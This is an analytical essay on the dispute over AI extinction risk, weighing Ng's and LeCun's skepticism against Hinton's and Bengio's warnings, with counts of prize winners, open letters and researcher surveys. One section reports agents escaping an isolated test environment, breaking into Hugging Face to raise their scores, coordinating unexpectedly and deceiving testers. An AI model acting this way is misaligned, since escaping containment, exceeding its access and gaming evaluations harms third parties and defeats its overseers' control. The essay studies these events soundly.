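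Aviation is also an odd example for Ng to choose, because it supports regulation at least as well as it supports his confidence in engineering. Governments certify aircraft, license pilots and investigate crashes, but Ng has opposed licenses for large AI models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants. She told Booth that safety means something very different in a nuclear plant than at a big technology company.

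Ng's other technical complaint is that the warnings are too vague. In 2023 he sought out people who worried about extinction and asked them how it would happen. Some mentioned a person using AI to make a biological weapon. Others thought an AI might wipe people out without noticing, as people have done to other species. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter in The Batch, the newsletter of his company DeepLearning.AI, he wrote that these answers amounted to "it could happen". He said he couldn't disprove that, just as he couldn't prove that radio signals from Earth won't attract hostile aliens.

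Yudkowsky and others usually reply that an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. That is true, but chess players are opponents by definition, and the dispute is over whether a superhuman AI would oppose people. Ng's comparison to aliens is also poor, because several companies are openly trying to build machines smarter than people, while nobody is spending hundreds of billions of dollars to attract aliens.

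### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents escaped a test environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would improve their scores. Outside investigators later found that agents OpenAI expected to work separately had communicated and split up the tasks, according to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*.

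LeCun and Ng both blamed the engineering. LeCun faulted the test environments and told Forlini that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. Ng said in New Delhi that these were problems for engineers to solve, and gave OpenAI some credit for now taking them more seriously. He said that nobody blames the hammer when a person dents a wall with it, and he suspects that companies would like to be able to say "my rogue AI did it".

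People with no obvious stake in LeCun's quarrel with Bengio said similar things. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said that the agent had cheated to do what OpenAI asked and hadn't gone rogue (Stokel-Walker, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Khlaaf objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control", saying that people confuse autonomy with a badly chosen reward (Common Dreams, *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*).

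Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, gave the most careful version of this view in a reply to Bengio that appears in The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'*. She argued that a system deceiving its testers is evidence about the developer's tests and safeguards, and doesn't show that the software has a will. She thinks the way people describe the deception affects which remedy they ask for. Those who say that the agent "wanted" something tend to ask for research on alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while those who blame the company ask for compulsory testing, incident reports and liability. Companies have reason to prefer the first description, because it makes a business decision look like an unavoidable accident.

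In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes extinction risk seriously, answered those who said that the AI had only followed instructions. He first gave the mitigating factors, including that OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual safeguards for the test and may have set up the environment badly. But he argued that misalignment was always going to come from an AI following instructions. In the best-known thought experiment on the subject, an AI follows an instruction to make as many paperclips as possible by turning the whole world into paperclips.

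Bengio's essay also answers much of Dignum's objection. He writes that a system "seeks" something in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight, and he says this wording doesn't excuse the developers. The two sides therefore largely agree on what happened. Both think that the agents were pursuing the task OpenAI gave them and did things OpenAI didn't want, and that OpenAI is responsible. OpenAI's own account has moved towards Bengio's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

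If LeCun is right, better test environments should end such incidents. Bengio thinks the incidents could become more severe as capabilities improve, unless developers change how they train models. A sealed environment can only help with tests, because customers buy agents to use email, browsers and company databases, which a sealed-off agent can't do. Misbehavior by agents in ordinary use would be better evidence for Bengio than the July attack, because nobody could blame it on a leaky test environment.

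The attack is much weaker evidence about extinction risk. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus pointed out that the system followed instructions and set no high-level goals for itself. It was trying to cheat on a test, which he found a bit less scary than trying to take over the world. The break-in is a real example of the second step of the extinction argument, a subgoal that nobody asked for, but it doesn't show whether people could stop a far more capable system with such a subgoal.

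### Publicity, money and regulation

In New Delhi, Ng gave three reasons why companies might exaggerate the dangers of AI. It gets them publicity. It also impresses investors, because a technology that could wipe out humanity must be powerful. And it encourages governments to pass rules that hold back competitors, especially groups that give their models away. The third is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves. If complying with a licensing law cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would hardly notice, but a university group that publishes free models would have to stop.

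LeCun made this accusation in October 2023, when he said that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were engaged in "massive corporate lobbying" that could leave a small number of companies in control of AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). Three years later he was still more worried about regulatory capture than about extinction, as De Agostini reported in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, also suspects the motives of AI leaders who talk about doomsday. Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*, reports that Huang puts the chance of doomsday at 0 percent.

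Ng was more careful in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween 2024 letter in The Batch. He described how people might become alarmists without being dishonest. They say something mild about the dangers of AI, get attention and praise, say something stronger, and then feel obliged to stay consistent. He also wrote that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that arguments about the substance carry the most weight. This is fair, and the psychology applies equally to people who have publicly dismissed the danger for a decade.

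His letter of March 2026, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, is harsher. Citing a British study of anti-AI messages, he attacks an "anti-AI coalition" that looks for whatever message will turn the public against AI. He compares the effect to the fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies promoted for years and which led to millions of early deaths from the air pollution of other fuels. He still says he respects the intellectual honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction.

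A common reply to the charge of marketing was that most of the biggest technology companies weren't warning about extinction. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had given such warnings, but the chief executives of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia mostly dismissed or minimized the risk. If the warnings were good for business, one would expect more companies to give them. This was a strong reply to the idea of an industry-wide campaign, but a weaker one to Ng's complaint about the companies that sell the most advanced models, because their leaders were the ones giving the warnings.

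The reply became weaker still in September 2026, when Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development. The Indian Express notes that the three have usually disagreed about regulation, and that their agreement has made people suspicious. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'* reports that the investor Steve Eisman thinks AI companies have no lasting advantage over their rivals and are "trying to manufacture a crisis" that will lead to regulation. But the industry still isn't united, since Huang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both rejected a broad slowdown.

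The skeptics disagree about whether the warnings work as publicity. Ng calls them "great PR", but LeCun told Forlini that they are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both could be partly right, since a warning might attract investors to one company while making the public hate the whole industry. An executive who wanted only to sell a product would therefore have reason to hesitate before issuing one.

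Marketing is a worse explanation for what employees have said. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic and wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt. BetaKit reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government that summer to control the pace of development. Ng called the September warnings a "wave of PR", according to NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*. But Constantin saw no sign of coordination and found that people were imitating Coxon's post.

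Even if Ng is right about every executive, so that they would give the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, it follows only that each of their warnings has a likelihood ratio of 1 and an observer should ignore them all. The warnings from Hinton and Bengio would count for as much as before.

Ng and LeCun also say the warnings do harm. In 2023 Ng wrote that some high school students were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might cause extinction. LeCun said in May 2026 that a small proportion of them were "kind of depressed" about it, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*. The evidence for this is thin, and in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*, Angelo (2026) found no research on how even the more familiar warnings about jobs affect high school students. If the harm is real, it is a good reason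 to speak carefully to teenagers, but it is not evidence about whether AI is safe.

### Effective altruism and the boundary of science

LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and said he meant effective altruism. He called the movement "super toxic" and said its followers inside AI companies suffer from a paranoia that leads them to make bad decisions. He also called Amodei "completely deluded", and thinks Amodei only pretends to keep his distance from the movement. Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views.

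Much of this is abuse, but it contains a serious argument. People who read the same books, go to the same events and depend on the same funders are likely to make the same mistakes. If AI companies hire many of their safety researchers from one small movement, several hundred worried employees might provide only as much evidence as a few independent witnesses.

This is hard to extend to Hinton and Bengio, who spent their careers on neural networks and started warning late. Open Philanthropy was among the early donors to Bengio's LawZero, but he had been warning for about two years by then. *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* quotes a 2023 online discussion in which LeCun, who thought the two men agreed with him, told Aaronson that neither believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the letter calling for a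 pause. By the end of May, both Hinton and Bengio had signed the statement on extinction.

Several of the skeptics' attacks are boundary-work. Ng places the claim outside science by calling it "science fiction", and LeCun does the same to the people who make it with the word "paranoia". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen did both in June 2023, when he divided the people warning about AI into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", as Fortune recounts. He portrays the Baptists as zealots from cult-like movements, and so treats a claim about technology as a religion. His Bootleggers are companies that want regulation to protect them from competition. That accusation isn't boundary-work, because a person can have a financial interest in a scientific claim.

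LeCun's argument about world models and Ng's comparison with aviation aren't boundary-work either, since they give the warners something to answer. Ng's complaint about vagueness is harder to classify. Edinburgh's anatomists used the same complaint to keep phrenology out, but they were also right that it was too vague to test.

LeCun and Ng mostly direct these attacks at companies, lobbyists, Amodei and effective altruists, and leave Hinton and Bengio alone. This fits the idea that eminent supporters protect a movement from the charge of amateurism. Loyalty might also explain it, since LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher.

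Some who dismiss extinction risk are just as critical of the AI companies. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls for intervention because he finds the people at these companies "far too weird" to act reasonably. Like Ng, Newport is doing boundary-work, but he uses it to argue for more control of the industry rather than less.

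Marcus is the best-known critic of this kind. In July 2026 he complained that OpenAI and Anthropic "love playing the doom card", and in September he rejected the idea that AI would kill everyone by 2030. But he also called the Hugging Face attack a wake-up call and wanted the industry to slow down or pause. Later The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had ignored two employees who worried about how the company monitored its models during tests. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) responded that the company should replace its management. He agrees with LeCun that the agents did what their programming made them do, with Ng that companies exploit fear, and with Bengio that development should slow down. Counting him as either a warner or a skeptic would leave out most of what he thinks.

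### Who stands to gain

Ng asks people to look at the incentives of those who warn about AI, but the skeptics have incentives too. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion to build world models. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, describes industry as the company's market. Its pitch to investors depends on language models being a dead end. LeCun previously spent 12 years at Meta, which gave away powerful language models and would have been hurt by the licensing rules he opposed.

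Ng runs DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to use AI, and co-founded Coursera, which sells online courses. The frightened students in his 2023 letter were taking courses designed by Kira Learning, which his investment firm, AI Fund, backs. He says he strongly favors open source. Huang's interest is the simplest, because Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, and they would buy fewer if they slowed down.

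On the other side, Altman and Amodei run companies that are heading for stock market debuts and that regulation could protect from cheaper rivals. Bengio's LawZero has funding from governments that take his warnings seriously. Hinton, who is retired, probably has the least to gain, although Ng would point out that famous people who warn about AI get attention and speaking fees.

These interests explain less than they seem to. LeCun was dismissing the danger long before he started AMI Labs, and Bengio was warning of it long before he started LawZero. Their opinions may be a reason they started those organizations. The interests matter more from now on, because they make it harder for either man to change his mind.

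### What changed between 2015 and 2026

| Date | Skeptic | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Ng | Worrying about killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars |
| June 2023 | LeCun | The idea of a grave threat to humanity is "preposterously ridiculous" |
| October 2023 | Ng | The arguments for extinction are vague, and nobody can prove a negative |
| October 2023 | LeCun | Leading AI executives are spreading fear to capture regulation |
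| December 2023 | Ng | The odds of extinction are about one in 10 million over a century |
| October 2024 | Ng | Incentives and a wish to stay consistent push people towards alarm |
| March 2026 | Ng | The AI community has beaten back the extinction argument |
| April 2026 | LeCun | Language models will not reach human-level intelligence |
| September 2026 | Ng | The warnings are a new wave of PR |
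| October 2026 | LeCun | The agent incidents were preventable, and Amodei is deluded |
| October 2026 | Ng | AI will become safe as airplanes did, through repeated engineering |

The accusation of regulatory capture has hardly changed since 2023. The greatest change is that the skeptics now rely less on the argument that the danger is far away, although LeCun still expects human-level AI to take a long time. Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu when he made his remark about Mars, and he said it was too early to work on the problem of killer robots, not that they were impossible. LeCun's comparison with turbojets in 2023 also depended on human-level AI not existing yet. By October 2026, AI agents had broken into another company's computers, and both men were arguing that the failures were real but that engineers could fix them.

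Ng now says that there is "important engineering work to be done to corral the AI systems". Much of what safety researchers do would fit that description. But he misjudged how the argument was going. Six months after writing that his side had beaten back the extinction argument, he told Bloomberg TV that he was "quite dismayed" to see it return. His views have therefore moved a little toward the third prediction, that safety research gains acceptance while the extinction claim stays contested. But he is only one person, and he may always have thought that making AI reliable was worthwhile engineering work.

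## How opinion divides among prize winners, signatories and surveyed researchers

Two famous skeptics, LeCun and Ng, and two famous warners, Hinton and Bengio, can make a field look evenly divided when it isn't. The idea of a counter-status contest assumes that the two sides have roughly equal rank. One can check this by choosing a group of eminent people before counting their opinions, because anyone who starts with the opinions can find a prize whose winners mostly share their view.

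### A count of the prize winners

The obvious group is the nine people who won the Turing Award for work on AI or machine learning and were alive in 2023, when the dispute became prominent: Edward Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy (1994), Leslie Valiant (2010), Judea Pearl (2011), Hinton, Bengio and LeCun (2018), and Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton (2024). The 2025 award adds nobody because it went to two founders of quantum information science, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *NAS members receive Turing Award for quantum cryptography*. A wider group includes the 2024 Nobel laureates whose prizes involved AI: John Hopfield, who shared the physics prize with Hinton, and Demis Hassabis, John Jumper and David Baker, who shared the chemistry prize for predicting and designing proteins.

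In the count below, "mixed" means that a person's record supports both the warner and skeptic labels, and "unknown" means that no letter or well-known statement shows which label fits.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* names Hinton, Bengio, Barto and Hassabis among the signers of the May 2023 statement on extinction. Hopfield signed that year's letter calling for a six-month pause, which warned of losing control of civilization, and he said after winning the Nobel Prize that recent advances unnerved him. Sutton expects AI to succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence and has argued that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. He counts as mixed because he accepts something close to the prediction of those who signed the warnings but rejects their alarm. Hassabis also counts as mixed because he signed the statement but describes himself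 as cautiously optimistic.

| Group | Warners | Skeptics | Mixed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award winners of 2018 (3 people) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Turing Award winners in AI or machine learning (9 people) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The same nine and the AI-related Nobel laureates of 2024 (13 people) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

LeCun is the only known skeptic in every row. At the very top of the field, then, skeptics look more outnumbered than the disagreement among the three deep learning pioneers suggests. But if all four Turing Award winners whose views are unknown were skeptics, skeptics would lead in that group by five to three. The people whose views are unknown may also include more skeptics than warners, because people who think an idea is silly often don't bother to say so, while warners have had several letters to sign.

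The count also depends on which prizes are included. It leaves out Ng, who has won neither a Turing Award nor a Nobel Prize. Including the main awards of the International Joint Conferences on AI would add Ng to the skeptics and Stuart Russell to the warners, along with many people whose opinions nobody has collected. Including every Turing Award winner would add Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who signed the extinction statement, but cryptography gives him no special authority on neural networks.

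The researchers who warn of extinction have a slight edge in citations. The Decoder noted that the 2023 signatories included the two most cited computer scientists, Hinton and Bengio. But LeCun's work is also among the most cited in the field, and differences in citations among the three are no reason to change one's mind about human extinction.

Official appointments are harder to interpret. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. LeCun sat on the commission that advised the French government on AI in 2023 and 2024. Bengio's post is more prestigious, but governments might have chosen him because they already took his warnings seriously. His appointment would then be partly a result of the movement's success, so it would be circular to use it to measure the rank that supposedly caused that success.

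Even if the skeptics are outnumbered, a single opponent of LeCun's standing is enough to stop those who warn of extinction from claiming that everyone who built deep learning agrees with them. But the prize lists don't support the claim that the field's greatest figures are "evenly split."

### Whether a prize for neural networks makes someone an expert on extinction

The argument for extinction risk draws on several kinds of knowledge. Machine learning researchers know a good deal about what developers can build and how reliably anyone can control it. Whether most goals lead to seeking power is partly a question for decision theory. Whether people could stop a machine that tried to take over depends on computer security, military power and politics, and winning a Turing Award isn't evidence of good judgment in those areas.

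Researchers have a poor record of predicting even what AI will be able to do. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Their combined forecast gave even odds that it would happen within 27 years, but OpenAI's model did it in less than three.

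That question was about the researchers' own technology, and they expected too little of it. Their error weakens the argument that powerful AI is too far away to worry about. It doesn't show that their estimates of extinction risk are too low, because a person can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still overestimate how dangerous it will be.

People with other kinds of expertise give quite different answers. In a 2022 study, Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100 (the study is described in the journal version of Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' survey, published in October 2025). Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38 percent. AI experts gave 3 percent, experts on nuclear and biological risks 2 percent, and general experts on existential risk 4.75 percent.

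The superforecasters, who had the best forecasting record, were the least worried, and the people who had chosen to study human extinction were the most worried. The superforecasters earned that record on questions that were resolved soon afterward, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. Still, their answer is a good reason not to treat Hinton's or LeCun's opinion as decisive.

### What people agree to when they sign a letter

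Open letters seem to make up for the small number of prize winners, since hundreds of people sign them. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that the May 2023 statement on extinction was only 22 words and that many of its signers had not signed the pause letter two months earlier. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause. The new statement was even less nuanced, but it didn't mention a pause.

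The organizers got more signatures by asking people to agree to less. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sign, and so could someone who put it at 50 percent. The head of a company that intended to keep building more powerful systems could also sign.

According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, the organizers also hoped to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously. A list of names works well for this because a researcher who had worried privately could now see that Hinton and Bengio worried too, and that many others had seen the same list.

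A list of signatures shows how many people signed but not how many read the text and declined, so it can't show what share of the field agrees. Skeptics can collect signatures too. In July 2023 the British Computer Society published a letter, with more than 1,300 signatures, that called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. Comparing the two lists doesn't show which opinion was more common.

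By October 2025 the request had become much stronger. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had signed the extinction statement, did not. All three still ran companies that were trying to build superintelligence.

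Under the condition about consensus, the ban would stay as long as eminent researchers such as Hinton and Bengio disagree with LeCun about whether superintelligence would be safe. Skeptics usually want governments to wait until scientists agree on the danger before restricting anything. The same disagreement can therefore support either a ban or doing nothing, depending on which side has to prove its case.

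*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and they wrote after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. Their request is more informative than an ordinary petition because they see systems that outsiders don't, and many of them own shares that a slowdown might make less valuable. But an employee could have signed out of fear of hacking, or of losing control of a race with other companies, and thousands of employees at these companies didn't sign.

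People who disagree about the danger of AI can sign the same letter, even a strongly worded one, and the list of signatures won't show their reasons. If a letter called an AI company unsafe, one person might sign because he thinks the company is helping to build something that could kill everyone, and another because she thinks it is frightening the public about something harmless while making money from it.

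### Asking researchers for a probability

With a survey, we at least know how many people were asked. The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that studies the future of AI. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked for everyone who had published the year before at any of six leading venues for AI research. They found addresses for 20,066 people and offered each $50 to take part. About 1,600 of the addresses didn't work. Of the remaining people, 2,778, or 15 percent, responded.

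Each respondent gave a probability for one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about extinction. Everyone also estimated how likely the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence" was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For this question, respondents were to assume that someone would build high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

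| What the question asked about | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| The same as the first, but within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

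The median is the middle answer, and the mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. If five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 63 percent, their median is 5 percent and their mean is 16.2 percent. Most researchers gave a much lower number than the mean, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the typical opinion, but quoting only the median would hide the people who are very worried. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent.

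Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, which Lichtenberg reports, is above the median but well within the normal range. Ng's estimate of one in 10 million over a century is far below the median, though many respondents gave answers close to zero.

The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the second question describes a less likely event than the first. But people who were asked the second question gave higher probabilities, by a margin that is unlikely to be chance. Mentioning a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. The inconsistency was larger on another topic. Researchers expected machines to have an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every job only by 2116, although a job is just a collection of tasks. These researchers have opinions about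 the future of AI, but they don't have precise probabilities in mind.

Other answers from the same survey make it hard to call the respondents either warners or skeptics. Fifty-five percent thought other people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of 11 traits that advanced systems might have by 2043, the median respondent rated only one, taking actions to gain power, as less likely than not. This trait is the second step of the extinction argument, so the typical researcher leaned towards LeCun on that point.

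### Asking researchers what worries them most

A group at University College London thought that asking for probabilities was the wrong approach. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024 they wrote to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, offering no payment. They analyzed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 included a written answer to the question, and sorted each answer into up to three of 51 categories.

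Only 3.4 percent of the answers mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came up most often, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job loss.

The low figure depends partly on the categories, because "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) were counted separately. If no answer was in more than one of the three categories, they add up to 8.4 percent, about as many as worried most about misinformation. That total would be too high, since someone who writes about alignment may be thinking of a chatbot that gives bad advice. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgment and that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

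The two surveys don't contradict each other, though newspapers could easily report them that way. A researcher might think that AI has a 5 percent chance of eventually causing human extinction and an 80 percent chance of filling the next election with fake videos. If Grace asked her for the probability of extinction, she would answer 5 percent. If O'Donovan asked what worried her most, she would answer fake videos, which would be recorded as misinformation. If every researcher were like her, the median in the first survey would be 5 percent, and nobody in the second would name extinction as their greatest worry.

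Her two answers may not be consistent. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people equals 400 million expected deaths, which ought to worry her more than any election. She may think that extinction is far off and that she can do nothing about it. Or she may have written "5 percent" to mean "I can't rule it out", and wouldn't bet on that number or plan her career around it. The second explanation would make the AI Impacts result much less alarming than it looks, but neither survey distinguishes between the two.

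O'Donovan and colleagues also found that respondents' worries were related to their beliefs about the technology. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in every area, was inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't. This fits LeCun, whose doubts about language models come before his doubts about extinction.

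LeCun may be the only prize winner who dismisses the danger, but many researchers shared his technical doubts, at least until recently. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Much of LeCun's skepticism about the danger rests on that claim.

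### The quarrel over method

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the same association, declined an invitation to the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". He objected mainly to questions that required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought people could use almost any answer to such a question to support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that respondents analyzed the risks carefully before giving a number, and he would rather fund research that did.

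The complaint about assumptions is fair for the question on long-run effects. It doesn't apply to the three extinction questions, where respondents estimated the chance that AI advances will cause extinction without being told to assume anything. Someone who thinks such machines are impossible could answer zero. The medians for those questions were at least as high as the one Dietterich objected to, so the assumption can't explain the result. His other complaint is stronger, because a typical respondent spent about 16 minutes on dozens of difficult questions, and the inconsistent answers about control are what one would expect from guessing.

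Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Ng makes the same complaint about vagueness. But respondents gave higher estimates on the one version of the question that named a mechanism, a loss of control.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers most of the criticism. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have decided whether to take part based on their views on extinction. Ninety-five percent of those who answered anything reached the end. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of superhuman machines, the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 percent, which is the best reply to the claim that worried people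 flooded the survey.

It is a weaker reply to the worry that irritated people stayed away, as Dietterich did. AI Impacts asked people why they didn't take part, but only 12 answered, and two of them objected to the likely consequences of such research. About 58 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, but respondents were only 15 percent of those who could have replied. If fewer than about 49 percent of the others would have said the same, it isn't the majority view. If only a quarter of them would have, the figure for the whole group is still about 30 percent. So a modest response bias could make it false that most AI researchers see at least a 5 percent chance, but even a large bias could leave a large minority who do.

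The 2023 survey also draws suspicion because Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety, paid for it. Grace replies that much of the money went to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on making a sample less biased in order to please a funder who wanted bias. The journal's review also gives some reassurance, since the article's associate editor, Virginia Dignum, has objected to how Bengio describes AI deception and is hardly an ally of those who warn about AI risk.

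Grace criticizes O'Donovan's survey in turn, and she has the stronger argument on sampling. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analyzed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3 percent of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts questions present researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, though the AI Impacts survey itself reports the variety at length. An open question also avoids the criticism that its wording made people think of extinction.

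Grace concedes that her questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is a more important problem than the response rates. Some respondents' comments suggest that they were thinking of something other than everybody dying. This makes no difference under the definition of existential risk used by those who warn about it, but a headline that gives 5 percent as the chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" overstates what respondents said.

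### Seniority and familiarity

Margaret Mitchell, who didn't answer her invitation to the survey, suggested to Scientific American that busy senior people would ignore it and leave it to their juniors. Grace and colleagues did find that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely as average to take part. The answers of those who did can still be compared with everyone else's.

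| Respondents | Gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|
| All | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| 5 or more years in their field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in their field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in their field | 48.0% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. That is right for citations but slightly understates the effect of experience, since the figure is almost 10 points lower among people with 20 years in their field. Older researchers have seen several waves of excitement about AI come to nothing, which might have improved their judgment or made them slower to notice that this wave is different.

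Among the most cited researchers, 56 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance and 44 percent gave less. The public disagreement among famous researchers therefore seems to reflect a division across the whole field. An official who tried to resolve the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun by asking more of their highly cited colleagues would find them divided too.

Perhaps the skeptics disagree because they know less about the argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students how familiar they were with various terms, including "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the second step of the extinction argument. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

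This is suggestive, but people who worry about AI go and read about it, so the concern may have come first. Field also chose some terms that few people outside one community would know, such as "coherent extrapolated volition", which Yudkowsky coined. Someone who doesn't know these terms isn't necessarily wrong about the risk. The sample was small, with a response rate of 10 percent, and Field recruited some of it through personal contacts and a safety fellowship. The explanation also fails for LeCun, who debated instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019 and still rejects it.

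Field's more useful finding may be how many respondents hold views that seem to belong to opposite camps. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. That position is sensible, but it gets very little attention in a debate between people who predict that everyone will die and people who dismiss the risk as science fiction.

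At the other extreme, 59 people who attended a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a similar question in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. They know the arguments better than almost anyone, but most of them took up this work because the arguments had convinced them. Their estimates show how worried the movement's leaders are and can't support a claim about what experts in general believe.

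### Before and after Hinton and Bengio spoke out

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, asking many of the same questions. Hinton and Bengio issued their warnings between the two surveys. If the warnings made other researchers more worried, estimates of the risk should have been higher in the second survey.

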